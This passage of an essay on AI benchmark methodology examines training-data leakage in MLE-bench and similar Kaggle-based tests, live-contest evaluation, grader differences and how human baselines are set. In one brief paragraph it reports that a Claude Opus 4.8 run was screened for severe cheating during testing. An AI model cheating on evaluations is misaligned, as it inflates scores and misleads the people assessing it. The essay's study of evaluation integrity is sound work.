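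That result is reassuring but doesn't rule out leakage. The check compared GPT-4o's score with the gold-medal score, and the most discussed contests may also have had the strongest entrants. A higher gold-medal score in those contests could have offset any benefit GPT-4o got from memory.

They also rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to remove Kaggle's name, the contest's name and any unnecessary text. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of contests with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −2.2 to +2.4 points. The experiment therefore does not rule out that more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals depended on recognising the contest.

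A model may also recognise a disguised task, particularly since the agents still got the contest's data. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues, 2025) tested models on well-known programming and mathematics problems after deleting or scrambling much of the text. The models could still solve problems that lacked key instructions and would have been unintelligible to a human reader. They could not do this with problems published after their training cutoff, which suggests that they were remembering the older ones. MLE-bench's disguise was much lighter, so the nearly equal medal rates could mean either that GPT-4o remembered nothing useful or that it recognised the contests anyway.

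The last check used a plagiarism detector to compare each agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks from the contest, and the rules disqualified anything over 60% similar. None of the medal-winning submissions were plagiarised. GPT-4o also searched the agents' logs for rule-breaking, and the team inspected the cases it flagged and found no violations. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that these tools can catch copied code but not a copied strategy. In a later presentation they wrote that they had not been able to show any effect of contamination, but that it was "still a worry".

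GPT-4o was also a poor choice for detecting the effect of known strategies, because it had trouble using the top entrants' ideas on MLRC-Bench and so would gain little from remembering such ideas. Newer models are much better at using them, so they could gain more from the same leaked material.

### Checks on newer models

*MLE-STAR* (2025) describes a Kaggle agent and checks whether the agent borrowed strategies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the agent's solutions with popular discussion posts from seven contests, 75 pairs in all, and judged every solution sufficiently novel. The check covers under a tenth of MLE-bench's contests, and a solution can differ from a post in most respects while sharing the one idea that made it succeed.

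Comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff is a more direct test. If the model does much worse on the newer tasks, memorized training data probably helped it on the older ones, unless the newer tasks are harder.

*DSEffi-Bench* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind on 1,000 data science problems from the programming site Stack Overflow. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved on average 3.5% fewer of the problems posted after June 2024 than of the earlier ones. GPT-5.4's score fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. Only 96 problems were posted after June 2024, so even GPT-5.4's fall could be due to chance. Averaging over models does little to reduce this uncertainty, because they were all tested on the same 96 problems. The comparison also used the same date for every model, and the newest models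 probably trained on text from well after June 2024. If they had seen problems from both periods, the small drop would be weak evidence about memorisation.

The clearest result comes from finance, where *MemTrial* (2026) tested whether models could recall past market returns when given only the date. They could for dates before their training cutoffs, but hardly at all for later ones. Portfolios proposed by GPT-4.1 mini did better than an equal split among the available assets by 0.08 percentage points a month before its cutoff, and worse by 0.08 after it. Hiding the dates did not narrow this gap, as the model was then 0.13 points ahead before the cutoff and 0.10 behind after it. Market changes and luck could explain some of the difference, but the recall test makes memorization a likely explanation. The result with hidden dates is further evidence that disguising a task may not stop a model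 from using memorized data.

In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of research ideas, models that could reproduce more of the papers behind the test scored slightly lower. The correlation was −0.32 across 21 models, and with so few models it could easily have arisen by chance. Nearly all the models also had training cutoffs before the papers came out, so there was very little they could have memorized. The result suggests that using recent papers kept leakage out of the test, but memorization might still help on older papers.

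None of these checks compares Kaggle contests from before and after a model's training cutoff, so they can't show how much leakage contributed to MLE-bench's recent medal rates. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* does give training on solutions as one of two reasons for dropping that benchmark of real software problems.

Cheating during the test also complicates recent results. *Praxist* (2026) includes a $38,370 run of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 75 MLE-bench contests. After a screen for severe cheating, 70 scores remained. Leaving out the other five contests can change the medal rate, since 45 medals would be 64% of 70 but 60% of 75.

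### Private tasks and new contests

Evaluators can write tasks and never release them, as TasteVal did. The solutions then can't be in a model's training data, but similar published work can be, so the model may still know a good strategy. Private tasks are expensive to write, and outsiders can't check whether they are fair. They also have no past contest to provide human scores, so evaluators have to recruit people to get a baseline.

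Using contests that opened after the model's training cutoff is cheaper. *TML-Bench* (2026) includes only Kaggle contests from late October 2025 onwards, tests only models with earlier cutoffs and turns off their internet access. But a model with a 2026 cutoff may have trained on the winning solutions, so the evaluators have to keep finding new contests or leave out the newest models. TML-Bench's overall scale also compares models only with each other. For each contest and time limit, the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so a model could score 1 on every contest and still lose to most of the human entrants.

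*AutoMind* (2025) uses 15 contests from MLE-bench and adds two recent ones because models had probably seen the old ones in training. Two contests can reveal a total collapse in performance on new problems, but they are too few to detect a moderate drop.

Organisers can also create contests for people and AI together. In *GNN-CB* (2026), expert volunteers and nine models attempted problems about graph neural networks, which learn from data about connected things, such as the atoms in a molecule. All were graded on the same hidden tests. In one contest, 17 volunteers scored between 0.435 and 0.900, with an average of 0.792, so the evaluators had to decide which figure to use as the human score. The models also worked under different conditions from the volunteers, since they had to plan before writing code and had a limited number of chances to repair it.

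### An AI agent in running contests

An evaluator can also enter an AI in a contest while people are still competing in it. The AI can't have read the winning solution, the official grader scores everyone on the same data, and the human entrants have access to current tools.

In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that used OpenAI's o4-mini model. They entered it in eight Kaggle contests that were still running, giving it up to 24 hours and one graphics chip for each. It placed ahead of 92.6% of competitors on average. The last column of the table shows which medal, if any, each rank would earn under MLE-bench's thresholds, whether or not the contest awarded medals.

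| Contest | Rank | Teams | Medal level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | gold |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | silver |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | silver |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | bronze |

All eight ranks were at medal level, whereas the same agent won medals in 36% of MLE-bench's 75 past contests. If the agent had relied mainly on memorised solutions, it should have done worse on the new contests, but the two groups differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure leakage. One new contest belongs to Kaggle's Playground series, which is meant for practice, and two had fewer than 70 teams. The ranks were also live leaderboard positions, so other teams could still overtake the agent in any contest that had not closed.

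Like human entrants, the agent could also read code that its competitors had made public. It beat the best public notebook in five of the eight contests. In the other three, copying that notebook would have done at least as well. Using public code is fair on Kaggle, but it means that a high rank partly reflects other people's work.

Live contests are therefore the best protection against leakage from past solutions, but evaluators can't choose the problems, set the dates or repeat the contest, and a later model can't enter once it is over. The human entrants may also be using AI. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day data science contest in October 2025 that let people use any AI tools they liked. It drew more than 400 registrations, and 29 teams with 80 members in total made successful submissions. The organisers then used the same scoring process on AI systems working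 without human help, to estimate where they would rank. This compared the systems with people who had AI help, which is a different baseline from the human scores on a 2015 leaderboard.

### New test sets, new graders and newer tools

Even without leakage, an AI tested on an old contest rarely faces the same conditions as the human entrants. Where Kaggle had not released the test data, MLE-bench usually held out 10% of the original training data as a new test set. The agents therefore have about 10% less training data than the human entrants had, which puts them at a slight disadvantage.

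The change can have a larger effect on ranks. Suppose the hospital contest's test set had 10,000 patients and the leading teams got about 80% of them right. With a new set of 10,000 similar patients, the same method's accuracy would typically change by about half a percentage point by chance. A harder set in the original contest would have lowered every human team's score, but a harder new set would lower only the AI's. In a closely packed field, the AI could move past many teams, or fall behind them, without being any better or worse.

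Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues also rewrote the contests' grading code and checked that the organisers' sample submissions and gold-medal submissions got results consistent with the leaderboard. This should catch a serious mistake in the data or the grader, though probably not a difference of half a point. Such small differences should mostly cancel out over many contests, so they matter more for a claim about one contest than for an overall medal rate.

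Grading can also favour people over models. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The original engineers' fixes pass because the benchmark's creators selected problems and tests for which they did, so the faulty tests penalise only solutions that differ from those fixes.

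Some old records can no longer be checked. According to *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), two of the contests behind MLE-bench have closed permanently, and their official data and submission pages are gone. An evaluator can still use a saved copy, but can't submit a new solution to Kaggle to check its score against the official grader.

Different hardware can also make a record hard to use. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that OpenAI reported using the NanoGPT Speedrun with a single H100 for less than a day. A training time on one chip isn't comparable with a record set on eight, so the human baseline has to be run again on the new hardware. In MLE-bench, hardware seemed to matter little for GPT-4o, which won medals in 9.1% of contests without a graphics chip, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences within the margin of error. The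 MLE-bench team saw no sign in the logs it read that GPT-4o had tried to use the second chip, so a model that made better use of its hardware might have gained more.

The agents' newer methods probably matter most. An entrant in a 2015 image contest may have spent months designing a network that a 2026 agent can outperform by downloading a free model. MLE-bench's difficulty labels don't correct for this, because they are estimates of how long an engineer would need today. A contest labelled as taking under two hours may have been very hard when people entered it.

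Rerunning the winner's published solution with only the outdated model replaced would help account for better tools. Suppose this raises the hospital contest winner from 80% to 84%, and an AI gets 83%. The AI has beaten the historical record, but not the winner's approach with modern tools. The rerun would also use the new test set and grader, which would remove those differences. It can't show what the winner would have done with the months that better tools would have saved.

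### Old results from recruited people

Recruited trials also go out of date, but evaluators have strong reasons to keep using them, since trials like RE-Bench, with dozens of expert attempts, are rare. In July, METR (2026) observed that most benchmarks for AI research report either no human baseline or only a score after 8 or 40 hours.

Evaluators have since reused its 2024 results to assess newer models. METR uses them in its time horizons, and Google DeepMind uses them in reporting a score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where 1 is still the score of the task authors' 2024 solutions.

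A fixed human score is reasonable for measuring whether AI has improved, because it lets researchers compare models from different years. It is less suitable for comparing AI with experts now. A person who attempted the training-script task in 2026 could use newer software and learn from two more years of published work on fast training. Newer models may also have learned from that work, and from anything published about the RE-Bench tasks. A recruited trial on a public task therefore becomes vulnerable to leakage, just as a Kaggle contest is.

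Evaluators could find out how far the human score has moved by having a few new people attempt the old tasks. Two attempts at each of RE-Bench's seven tasks would take 112 hours and cost about $13,300 at TasteVal's hourly rate. These fourteen attempts could show whether experts now routinely pass scores that few reached in 2024, though they would be too few to give a precise new baseline.

### Which tools the expert may use

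Anyone running the new attempts would also have to decide which AI tools the experts may use, a choice that mattered much less a few years ago. In METR's November 2026 pilot on speeding up a fine-tuning script, people randomly assigned Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

If an AI working alone matches the result that people reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, an evaluator could report that its result equals a day's work by an expert. Compared with the work of people who used Fable 5, the same result equals little more than half a day's work. Both groups are experts with AI help, so a description such as "human researchers with AI assistance" would not distinguish them.

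This pilot tested only one task, speeding up a script, where progress is easy to measure, so the factor of 1.8 may not apply to research in general. The random assignment makes the finding useful here, because without it the better result might have come from more skilled people choosing the newer model.

As with Anthropic's take-home exam, a human score achieved with an AI assistant rises whenever the assistant improves. An AI that fails to beat this score may still be better than any person working without help, because the score comes from a person and another AI working together. The gap between the AI's score and the assisted human's score shows what the person adds, which helps a company decide whether it still needs researchers, but it doesn't show whether AI has passed unaided human ability.

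Comparing two assistants also avoids the main problem in METR's earlier experiment, which was that some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Some participants also told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI. In the pilot, everyone had an AI and worked on the same task, so neither problem arose. But comparing two assistants can't show how either group would have done without AI.

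Old records still have the advantage that people produced them without help from modern AI. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025) compares AI-written programs for a delivery-planning game with 17 programs that people wrote before modern language models. Twelve of them came from a 2020 postgraduate course, where students had two to three weeks alongside their other work. These students could not have used ChatGPT, which was released two years later. If the AI being tested has not seen their code, this record may be a more trustworthy measure of what people can do unaided than a new trial in which participants promise not to use AI.
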